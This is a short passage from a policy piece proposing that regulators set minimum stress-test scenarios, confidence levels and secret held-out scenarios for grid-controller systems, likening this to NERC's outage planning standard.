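As a workable compromise, regulators could set the parts of the test that shouldn't depend on the company. They could require a minimum set of disturbances for grid controllers, including frozen meters, learned false readings and a storm that cuts two lines along with their data. They could also set the confidence level and have an independent group keep some scenarios secret. The acceptable failure rate could still vary with the number of people at risk, as long as the regulator or grid operator approved it before the tests began. NERC's planning standard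 already does something similar for outages by specifying what planners must simulate and what the grid must withstand.
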